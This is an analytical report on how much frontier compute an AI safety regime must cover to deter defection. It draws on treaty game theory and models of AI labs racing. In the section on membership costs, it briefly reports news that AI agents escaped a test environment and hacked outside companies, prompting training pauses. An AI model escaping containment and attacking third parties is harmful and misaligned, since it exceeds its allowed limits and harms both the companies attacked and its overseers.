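# How much frontier compute an AI safety regime must cover before defection stops paying

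## What coverage means and how a partly covered regime falls apart

Frontier compute is the stock of AI chips that can train and run the most capable AI models at scale. Because chips differ in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as powerful as an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, counts as two. A safety regime is a common set of safety obligations that a law, treaty or pledge places on AI developers. Its coverage, c, is the share of frontier compute whose users it binds. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and developers inside the regime held 7 million, c would be 0.7.

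Safety obligations take money and time. A developer outside the regime avoids them and can use the advantage to take customers, staff and chips from the developers inside, who then have a reason to leave as well. A regime therefore needs enough coverage to keep its members, and the amount needed depends on what each of them loses by staying.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators can count chips before a model is trained, when its danger cannot yet be measured. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect proxy for risk because it is measurable, frontier training requires it, and regulators can act on it before a dangerous capability appears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that outsiders who monitor or operate data centers may be able to verify the compute figures. A rule that applies only above a compute threshold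 also exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year.

There is less agreement on where to set the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give figures would ban training runs above limits that vary by a factor of 1,000, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

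Training compute is a flawed measure. The California report notes that a fixed limit goes stale as algorithms improve, that compute predicts risk only loosely, and that developers now get more out of a model by using more compute when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier performance while staying under a training limit, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Both conclude that training limits work best as a first filter. These objections apply somewhat less to coverage, which counts the chips that run models as well as those that train them. A developer that makes up for a small training run by using more compute afterwards still needs chips to do so. Better algorithms remain a problem, since they let the same uncovered chips do more each year.

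### What membership costs

The largest disadvantage is probably delay. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company holds back a model that reaches a "High" capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. Accidents cause delay too. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic later paused some of its training after similar incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If a developer waits three months while its rivals keep to that trend, their largest runs will be about 1.4 times the size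 of its own.

Compliance also involves paperwork and people to check it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk assessments that the company carries out with California and EU law in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports and for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Safety work also uses compute. An early version of Anthropic's policy set the figure for elicitation (finding out the most a model can do) at 1 percent of compute, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024. Developers publish little about the total cost.

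### Four kinds of defection

A developer or a state can escape these costs by staying out, leaving, relocating or cheating.

The simplest way to defect is to stay out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the problem of free riding, in which countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages than accept the same restrictions. The voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026 is an example of a partly covered regime. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six are American, so the accord covers no developers from other countries.

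Leaving means joining and then withdrawing. The nearest example is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company first promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that total risk depends on every frontier developer and that one which slows down alone just falls behind. An insider's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the text had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The example is imperfect because Anthropic abandoned a promise it had made alone, not a pact that others were keeping. It also acted on an expectation, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued development,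 had not yet arisen.

A developer relocates when it moves a training run, a subsidiary or its chips to a place where the rules do not apply, perhaps while staying a member in name. Anthropic asks countries to harmonize their rules for roughly this reason, to avoid a race to the bottom. There is little direct evidence about relocation by AI developers, but tax havens and ship registries offer a better record of how firms behave.

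Cheating, or breaking the rules in secret, is fairly easy under current law. Existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on those figures in any of the jurisdictions it examines. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark argue that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the temptation to cheat is enormous because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result formally in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they model two firms that each choose how fast to develop. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more attractive.

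Other members can see a refusal or an exit and respond to it. But relocation and cheating leave c unchanged on paper while reducing the compute that actually operates under the rules. Effective coverage therefore excludes compute that has leaked away or whose use nobody can check. Even honest membership can mean little if the rules are vague. All the frontier companies have adopted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that these thresholds differ substantially and often depend on in-house tests that outsiders struggle to verify. They add that one company's weaker threshold puts pressure on the rest to match it.

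### How one exit causes the next

The best-known example of members leaving one after another comes from insurance, where economists call it adverse selection. An insurer might have four customers who expect medical bills of $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year. It can't tell who expects which, so it charges everyone the average, $250. If nobody will pay more than their own expected bills, the customers expecting $100 and $200 drop out. The insurer then charges the other two their average, $350, so the one expecting $300 drops out too, leaving one customer.

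Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, mathematically derive the same kind of chain in a setting closer to AI regulation. Banks pool what they know about money laundering by training a shared detection model. Each bank detects more as others join, but it must pay for the investigations that follow and is harmed by what it reveals to competitors. Unless the scheme rewards contributions, the bank with the least to gain leaves, the shared model gets worse, and other banks leave too. The paper's simulations, which use synthetic transactions, examine dishonest reporting and do not test whether banks leave in this way.

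An AI safety regime differs from an insurance pool in ways that mostly make it less stable. The pool loses the people who are cheapest to insure, while the regime loses the developers for whom safety costs the most. Someone who drops health insurance has to pay their own bills, but a developer that leaves the regime still benefits from whatever safety the members produce. It also releases its models sooner, wins customers, and spends the revenue on chips that members would otherwise have bought or rented. Compute does move between developers; TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* mentions in passing that Anthropic gained processing power from SpaceX AI. Each exit therefore lowers the benefit of staying and raises its cost. Insurance pools unravel because customers know something the insurer does not, but a safety regime can unravel even when every developer is fully informed, so better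 disclosure alone would not save it.

Suppose five developers, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of frontier compute, and all five belong to a regime. A stays only while total coverage, including its own share, is at least 50 percent. B needs at least 60 percent, C needs 80 and D needs 95. These figures are the developers' joining thresholds, written c*. A developer's threshold is the lowest effective coverage at which it is better off inside the regime than outside. The payoff formula determines these thresholds. Now suppose that E, the smallest developer, leaves.

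| Who leaves | Coverage it needs (%) | Coverage it faces (%) | Coverage after it leaves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | 100 | 90 |
| D | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| A | 50 | 30 | 0 |

When a developer with a tenth of the compute leaves, the whole regime collapses. Even A leaves, though it needed only half coverage to stay. But if C's limit were 70 instead of 80, C would stay after D left, as would A and B, and the regime would settle at 75 percent coverage.

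Small changes in one member's limit can therefore greatly affect how much coverage remains, and they preserve more of it when made early in the chain. Lowering D's limit by five points, to 90, stops the collapse at 90 percent coverage. Lowering C's limit by five points instead stops it at 75 percent, and lowering B's by the same amount stops it at 55 percent.

Whether the regime survives also depends on who leaves first. The example has the smallest developer leave first, which has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices, and that a rival's choice in one round strongly predicted the player's own in the next. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, assume that large, well-informed banks do better alone and so need more persuading to join. If A leaves first, the regime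 fails even if C's limit is 70. Coverage drops to 70, then to 55 when D leaves, to 35 when C leaves, and to 10 when B leaves, which leaves only E.

The example also holds each developer's share of compute fixed, which favors the regime. Suppose the regime has settled at 75 percent coverage, and D and E, free of its burdens, draw 6 points of compute away from the members. Coverage falls to 69 percent, below C's limit of 70, so C leaves and defections start again even though nobody's preferences have changed.

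Real developers do not publish limits like these, but Anthropic comes close. An appendix to its policy commits it to match its competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying development if necessary. This commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Measured over developers near the frontier, that is a limit of 100 percent. The same appendix commits Anthropic to delay while it has a clear lead, whatever others do. Its limit therefore depends on its lead, and in a realistic version of the table, a member's limit would rise as its lead shrinks.

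### Stable is not the same as safe

A regime that settles at 75 percent coverage is stable, in the sense that no remaining member wants to leave, but it doesn't necessarily keep risk low. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has run ahead of safety research and institutions, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If AI risk works like that, D or E can set the risk for all five developers by reaching the frontier, however careful A, B and C are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about commercial risk, that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry.

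Risk depends on the absolute amount of frontier compute outside the regime. In the imaginary world of 10 million H100-equivalents, 90 percent coverage leaves 1 million outside. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, of which a large training run can use perhaps 40 percent. A million of them would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold of the loosest proposed ban, in about 29 days. At 99 percent coverage, the remaining 100,000 chips would need around ten months. Either level of coverage might be more than enough to keep members in, but neither prevents a banned training run if one outsider controls all the uncovered chips.

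Partial coverage can still reduce risk for a time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that trails the leader adds no risk until it overtakes, so if the members are ahead and slow down, everyone is safer until the outsiders catch up. Favaro and Clark warn in *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown which merely lets the least cautious actors catch up could leave everyone less safe. The same regime could therefore make everyone safer at first and less safe a year later. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the outsiders start and what the members do with the time.

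The five-developer regime with C's limit at 80 has the opposite defect. No outsider can raise the risk while all five belong and comply, but the regime collapses if it loses its smallest member.

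## Write down when joining pays more than staying out

The level of coverage above which a developer gains by joining depends on its payoffs inside and outside the regime, and both usually change with coverage. If the inside payoff rises faster, joining becomes the better choice beyond some level of coverage. If the outside payoff rises just as fast, each new member also makes staying out more attractive, and there may be no such level. Economists have studied both cases for environmental treaties, which face the same difficulty because nobody can force a country to sign.

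### When outsiders get the full benefit

The economist Scott Barrett makes the pessimistic case. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that when many countries share a resource, voluntary treaties can achieve little more than having no treaty. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a simpler version of the argument that needs only arithmetic.

Each country chooses whether to contribute to a public good, such as cleaner air. A contribution costs the contributor k and gives every country, including non-contributors, a benefit b. (Barrett writes the cost as c, but this report uses c for coverage.) Because k is larger than b, a country loses by contributing alone. But each contribution is worth nb to all n countries together, which is more than k, so they would all gain if everyone contributed.

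Suppose s countries sign a treaty and contribute. Each member earns bs − k, and each outsider earns bs. Without a treaty, everyone earns zero. Members therefore gain from the treaty only if bs is larger than k, so s must be larger than k/b. The smallest profitable treaty has k/b members, rounded up to a whole number.

With ten countries, b = 1 and k = 3.5, three members would each earn 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so a treaty of three is worse for its members than no treaty. Four members each earn 0.5, while the six outsiders each earn 4. A fifth country would earn 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining but earns 4 outside, so it stays out. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then scrap the treaty and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero.

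A treaty of all ten countries would get each of them 6.5, but it would not last. If one country leaves, the other nine still get 5.5 each by keeping the treaty, so they keep it, and the country that left gets 9. The next country has the same incentive to leave. This is the same unraveling as with developers A to E, except that it stops when four countries are left, because another exit would end the treaty.

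Barrett also found that treaties attract many members mainly when they achieve little. The table still uses ten countries and b = 1, and varies only the cost of contributing.

| Cost of contributing (k) | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all ten contributed | Total gain under the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

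When the cost of contributing is low, the ten countries could gain 85 in total but gain only 17. All ten join only when the cost cancels out nearly all of the benefit. Members stay because the others threaten to stop contributing if one leaves, but the others will do so only if the treaty is no longer worth keeping without that country. When the cost is low, a large treaty is still worth keeping after one country leaves, so the threat is not credible. In Barrett's most extreme example, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 149, 150 countries stay in the treaty and each gains 1.

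These small coalition sizes depend on the details of the model, so they may not carry over to AI. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) works through another case that also produces a small coalition. Countries choose how much to contribute, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. At most three countries join, whatever the costs and benefits. The paper also describes models with larger coalitions, for example where countries negotiate how long the agreement lasts.

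Barrett's model also assumes identical countries, whereas frontier developers differ. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) allows costs and benefits to vary between countries and finds that these differences can help cooperation, even reversing Barrett's result. One country may gain so much from the public good that it stays in the agreement whatever the others do. A developer with a great deal to lose from a rival's accident might do the same in a safety regime, though nobody has shown that one would.

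But real people may refuse even the treaties that the theory allows. In the example, outsiders earn eight times as much as members. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, had laboratory subjects decide whether to join a coalition to provide a public good. For the same number of required members, fewer coalitions formed when the gap between outsiders' and members' payoffs was larger. McEvoy and Stranlund attribute this to some people preferring to block a profitable deal rather than watch free riders do better from it.

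If the ten players were developers with equal shares of frontier compute, the stable regime would cover 40 percent of it. That is probably too little to make anyone much safer, since developers outside the regime could train anything on the other 60 percent.

### When joining becomes more attractive as others join

Everything in Barrett's example follows from one assumption, that outsiders get as much from each contribution as members do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, relax it. In a simplified form of their model, an outsider gets only a from each contribution, where a is smaller than b. If m other countries contribute, joining pays b(m + 1) − k and staying out pays am. Joining is the better choice when

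m > (k − b) / (b − a)

The right-hand side is a tipping point. Below it nobody wants to join, and above it everybody does.

In the ten-country example, k − b is 2.5. If outsiders get nothing (a = 0), the tipping point is 2.5, so a country wants to join once three others have. If outsiders get half the benefit, the tipping point is 5, so a country needs six others to have joined before it wants to. If they get three quarters, the tipping point is 10, which nine others can't reach. As a approaches b, the tipping point grows without limit, which brings back the public-good case.

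If a regime has a tipping point, its founders may not need to persuade everyone to join. Heal and Kunreuther (2012), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, use the term "tipping set" for the smallest group of players who can bring in all the rest by joining. They show that a climate treaty has a tipping set if the cost of joining falls as more countries join, and staying out carries a cost that does not shrink and eventually exceeds the cost of joining.

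Unleaded gasoline is a real-world example. The United States switched first and paid to find a new additive and work out how to modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers that exported there had to build engines for the new fuel anyway. By the time other countries considered switching, most of the cost was gone.

Heal and Kunreuther also give a numerical example in which the tipping set is a single player. Ten players choose whether to join, and each who joins gets a payoff equal to the number of others who have joined. The payoff from staying out is 0.91 for player 1, 1.82 for player 2, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. At first nobody has joined. If player 10 joins, player 1 can get 1 by joining instead of 0.91, so it joins too. Player 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the other players follow in order until all ten are members. If player 10 later leaves, player 9 gets 8 by staying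 in and 8.19 by leaving, so it also leaves, and the rest follow in reverse order.

Full membership in this example is not quite an equilibrium by Heal and Kunreuther's own numbers, although they describe it as one. With everyone in, player 10 earns 9 but could earn 9.1 by leaving, so somebody would have to keep paying it at least 0.1 to stay. The error is small, but it matters for AI because the player whose membership brings in the others is also the one with the best alternative to joining, and a developer with a large lead could be in that position. Persuading it to sign would not be enough if it could do better by leaving afterwards.

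Members can also create a tipping point by penalizing countries that stay out. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that trade sanctions can do this. Supplying the public good still costs each country more than it gets back, but each now prefers to be a member if enough others are. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, bans trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation when paired with a minimum participation clause.

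A tipping point is useful only if players expect to reach it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that gives each of the others a 50% chance of joining will therefore stay out.

An experiment tested this on groups of five students. When a player needed three of the other four to cooperate before cooperation paid, and any one player could impose the sanctions game on the group, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 coordinated very successfully. When a player needed all four others, every group tried it and fewer than half succeeded. Five students playing for a few euros are very different from five AI companies, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. A high threshold can keep a regime from forming even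 when everyone would gain from it.

In the 2015 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between a public-good game and a tipping game. Every group that chose the tipping game contributed in full. But when the tipping game paid at most 8 per player, compared with a possible 10 in the public-good game, only half the groups moved to it, and the rest stayed in the public-good game hoping to earn the 10.

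### A formula for one developer

A model posted in August 2026 applies this reasoning to an AI developer deciding whether to join a governance mechanism. Membership is worth V₀ at zero coverage and gains a further ΔV as coverage rises to 1, in equal steps, so at coverage c it is worth V₀ + ΔV × c. Against this the developer sets C, the cost of following the rules, and e, the loss it should expect from wrongful sanctions. A regulator that fines cheaters will sometimes fine an honest developer by mistake, and e is the chance of that mistake multiplied by the fine. Joining breaks even when

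c* = (C + e − V₀) / ΔV

At the model's baseline, V₀ is 0, ΔV is 0.80 and C is 0.20. The fine is 1.46 and an honest developer has a 6 percent chance of paying it, so e is 0.0876. The threshold is 0.2876 / 0.80, or about 0.36. The units could be billions of euros, but the values are illustrative and none comes from data. They are useful for seeing how the threshold moves. Halving ΔV, for instance, would double it to 0.72.

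The model also fixes the outsider's payoff at zero, whatever the coverage. That simplifies the algebra but leaves out the problem at the center of Barrett's work. If outsiders benefit from the cleaner air or, in this case, the safety that members pay for, their payoff depends on coverage.

The extension below puts the outsider's payoff back in. It is original, none of the works discussed here contains it, and nobody has tested it. It adds three terms:

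- L is the value of the lead that a developer gains by staying outside and skipping the rules.
- W is the free-riding gain, the safety an outsider would enjoy at full coverage without paying for it.
- P is the outsider penalty at full coverage, such as denied chips or closed markets.

W and P both grow in proportion to coverage, since a few members can neither make the world much safer nor shut anyone out of much. At coverage c, staying out is therefore worth L + Wc − Pc. Setting that equal to the value of joining gives

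c* = (C + e + L − V₀) / (ΔV + P − W)

The numerator is how much worse joining is than staying out when no one else has joined. The denominator is how much more attractive joining becomes, relative to staying out, as coverage goes from 0 to 1, and it corresponds to b − a in the tipping game. If the numerator is positive and the denominator is zero or negative, more coverage never makes joining worthwhile. If the denominator is positive but smaller than the numerator, the threshold is above 1, which no regime can reach.

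There is good reason to give the lead its own term, L. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives a related condition for a leading country whose rival has paused. The more that racing would improve the leader's odds of winning, the worse a catastrophe has to be before the leader prefers to pause too. In that model, the leader would also suffer any catastrophe it caused, so L should be the value of the lead minus the danger that a defector brings on itself.

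### How free riding changes the answer

Set L and P to zero for now and keep the fine at 1.46, so that only the free-riding gain changes.

| Free-riding gain at full coverage (W) | Joining threshold (c*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | none |

A free-riding gain of 0.4 means that outsiders get half of what rising coverage adds to the value of membership. That doubles the coverage threshold to 0.72. The threshold rises faster at higher gains. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.2 adds 12 percentage points, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 24. Above a gain of about 0.51, no level of coverage makes joining better than staying out.

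The other terms matter more when the gain from free riding is large. With W at 0.4, a lead worth 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.72 to 0.97. A penalty of 0.4 would cancel the free-riding gain and bring the threshold back to 0.36. Small differences between developers also have large effects. At this level of free riding, a difference of 0.08 in the cost of joining would account for the whole gap between developer B's limit of 60 percent and developer C's limit of 80 percent.

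Whether W is likely to be that large depends on what kind of safety the regime produces. Research that members publish helps everyone, which makes W large. A shared testing service or access to members' chips helps only members, which raises ΔV without changing W. Restraint is harder to classify because an outsider benefits when its rivals avoid a disaster but gets little protection from the risks of its own models.

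Restraint also makes it doubtful that benefits grow in equal steps as coverage rises. If the most advanced developer sets the risk for everyone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, most of the safety arrives only when the last few frontier developers join. A rough way to represent this is to let benefits both inside and outside the regime grow with the square of coverage. The threshold then rises from 0.36 to 0.60 without free riding, and from 0.72 to 0.85 with W at 0.4. The limit on the free-riding gain stays at 0.51 because it comes from comparing payoffs at full coverage, which are the same in both versions.

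The formula also sets the threshold too high for some large developers. It compares both payoffs at the same coverage, which is close enough for a developer with 1 percent of frontier compute. But a developer with 30 percent lowers coverage by 30 points when it leaves, and so loses some of the safety it would have enjoyed as an outsider. With W at 0.4, that loss is worth 0.12 and lowers the developer's threshold from 0.72 to 0.42. A stronger form of this effect keeps Barrett's four members together, because the treaty would end if any one of them left. The effect helps the regime only while the free-riding gain exceeds the outsider penalty. If the penalty is larger, a big developer's exit also weakens the sanctions it will face.

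### Joining does not mean complying

A developer that joins can still cheat. The 2026 model treats this as a separate choice. A cheater saves the cost of compliance C, makes an extra gain G and pays H to hide what it is doing. If the chance of a sanction is p for a cheater and q for an honest member, and the fine is F, then following the rules pays more than cheating when

(p − q) × F > G + C − H

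At the baseline, p is 0.50, q is 0.06, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10. The left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.45, so honesty is the better choice. Any fine above about 1.02 would be enough.

This condition does not depend on coverage. A secret cheater gets the same membership benefits as a member that complies, so those benefits cancel out. A regime could therefore cover every chip in the world and still have members that cheat. A penalty on outsiders doesn't directly deter cheating either, since a cheater avoids it by joining. A harsh penalty may even bring in developers that don't intend to follow the rules.

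A higher fine deters cheating, but it also makes joining less attractive because it costs honest members more when the regulator fines them by mistake. In the model without free riding, any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 deters cheating and keeps joining worthwhile at 60 percent coverage. With a free-riding gain of 0.4, a developer will join at the same coverage only if the fine is below 0.67, which is too low to deter cheating. At that gain, coverage must reach about 65 percent before any fine can both deter cheating and keep joining worthwhile.

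Better detection eases the conflict. If the chance of catching a cheater fell from 50 to 25 percent, the smallest effective fine would rise to 2.37, and the joining threshold at that fine would be 0.86 with W still at 0.4. A regime that is bad at catching cheaters therefore needs more coverage to attract honest members.

Barrett disputes that cheating needs this much separate attention, arguing that the worst a member can credibly do is behave as it would outside the treaty. If the treaty can punish leaving severely enough to prevent it, it can also punish any lesser breach, so once members have no reason to leave, compliance comes "free-of-charge". Harstad, however, points out that a country decides once whether to join but every day whether to comply, and that a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice.

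For AI, Harstad's second point seems decisive. Barrett's argument works if the other members see a breach about as quickly as they would see an exit, but a secret training run can go unnoticed for much longer. If members expel the developers they catch, a cheater risks losing everything that membership was worth, so wider coverage helps to deter cheating. But members have to catch the cheater before its lead is so large that expulsion no longer matters.

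## Estimate what a lead gained by defecting is worth

Nobody can directly observe L, the value of the lead a developer gains by defecting, so estimates come from models of AI competition. These models calculate how much a head start improves the odds of winning, what the winner gets, and how much danger the faster developer creates for itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) began this line of work with a model in which teams skimp on safety to build advanced AI first.

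### What a month is worth to a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A lab that uses less compute for capability reaches the end of this period later, which gives safety research longer to reduce the danger.

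Each lab that gets through the period keeps a basic value, B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. If none of the three labs is ahead, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and so expects 2B in total. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, which compounds to a factor of 2.5 over a year. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value for all three.

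Suppose one of three level labs considers waiting another month. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because later money is worth less. Its chance of the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5 percent. In return it reduces the danger, but only at its own project. A month's delay by one lab removes a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would remove at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe.) In symbols, the hurdle is

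Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent.

A month's delay is much easier to justify when a rule delays all three labs together. No lab falls behind a rival, and the labs count all of the danger they remove, so the delay is worth it if it removes just 0.25 percent of the danger. A lab racing the others would need the delay to remove 33 times as much.

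| Situation | Compute spent on capability (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| They race, but a head start counts half as much | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| A common rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

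These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to the value that produces this split. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore follows from that assumption and is not evidence about real labs.

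The result also depends on how risky racing is. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the fitted hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, about seven times the common rule's. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because labs would exceed the assumed speed even if doing so won them nothing.

It's harder to say how much of the danger comes from the prize. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if labs first take full account of the danger their own research creates, the prize explains only 39 percent of the gap. Neither figure is right by itself, because the prize and the labs' failure to account fully for that danger multiply each other's effects.

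The model's most useful result for a safety regime may be that labs race harder when they do more safety work but remain free to choose their speed. If all three raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If they devoted 25 percent to safety and followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. In this model, the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, would not change the labs' reasons to race.

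### What one lab can do alone

Gan also works out what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's capability spending (% of compute) | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows (%) | Chance if a rule binds all three (%) | Share of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

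In the first row, the other labs cut their own spending from 50 to 35 percent. This slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, which would be about 61 percent without any response. But the restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Even allowing for the lower risk, its expected payoff drops by about a fifth.

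If the three labs have equal compute, restraint by one lab covers 33 percent of the compute and achieves 27 to 30 percent of the full benefit. This only weakly supports the assumption that safety benefits grow roughly in proportion to coverage, because the model assigns a third of the danger to each lab from the start. If the most advanced lab sets the risk for everybody, restraint by one of three equally advanced labs would achieve much less.

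Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to restraint only if the prize is large enough relative to what each lab keeps anyway, and at the baseline values they don't respond to a small act of restraint.

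The two models' results are closer on the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. With Gan's baseline prize, the hurdle for slowing down rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Coverage alone doesn't capture this problem, because four outsiders that share 30 percent of frontier compute might race harder than one outsider that holds the whole 30 percent.

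In the Bueno de Mesquita model, firms in a market above a certain size race to achieve AGI even though its expected value for them is negative. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. A developer in that position could badly want a safety regime and still refuse to be the first to join.

### When two firms can pace themselves

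In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about profit can sometimes keep to a safe pace without a regulator. Whether they do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, and the firms race. If the danger is high, a leader does better by slowing down, at least briefly, even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, each firm paces if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't.

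One of their examples lies in this middle range. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races, so it races. But two evenly matched firms that both slow down would each earn 0.40. They would do better by cooperating, but doubt about the other firm stops them. The middle range is wider, and trust therefore matters more, when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits.

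In the middle range, the threat of a future race deters the firms from defecting, so a long lag in seeing a rival's progress is especially damaging there. At high risk, pacing can last no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that when monitoring is too weak, both firms may race until disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Gan mostly because the firms in their models have different options. Gan's labs each choose one speed and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so none can threaten to speed up if another cheats. This assumption overstates the value of a lead if rivals would notice and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, but there are only two of them, and both are part of any understanding they reach. A regime with outsiders is a harder case, because members that race to punish an outsider also give up the safety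 they joined for.

### Two rival states

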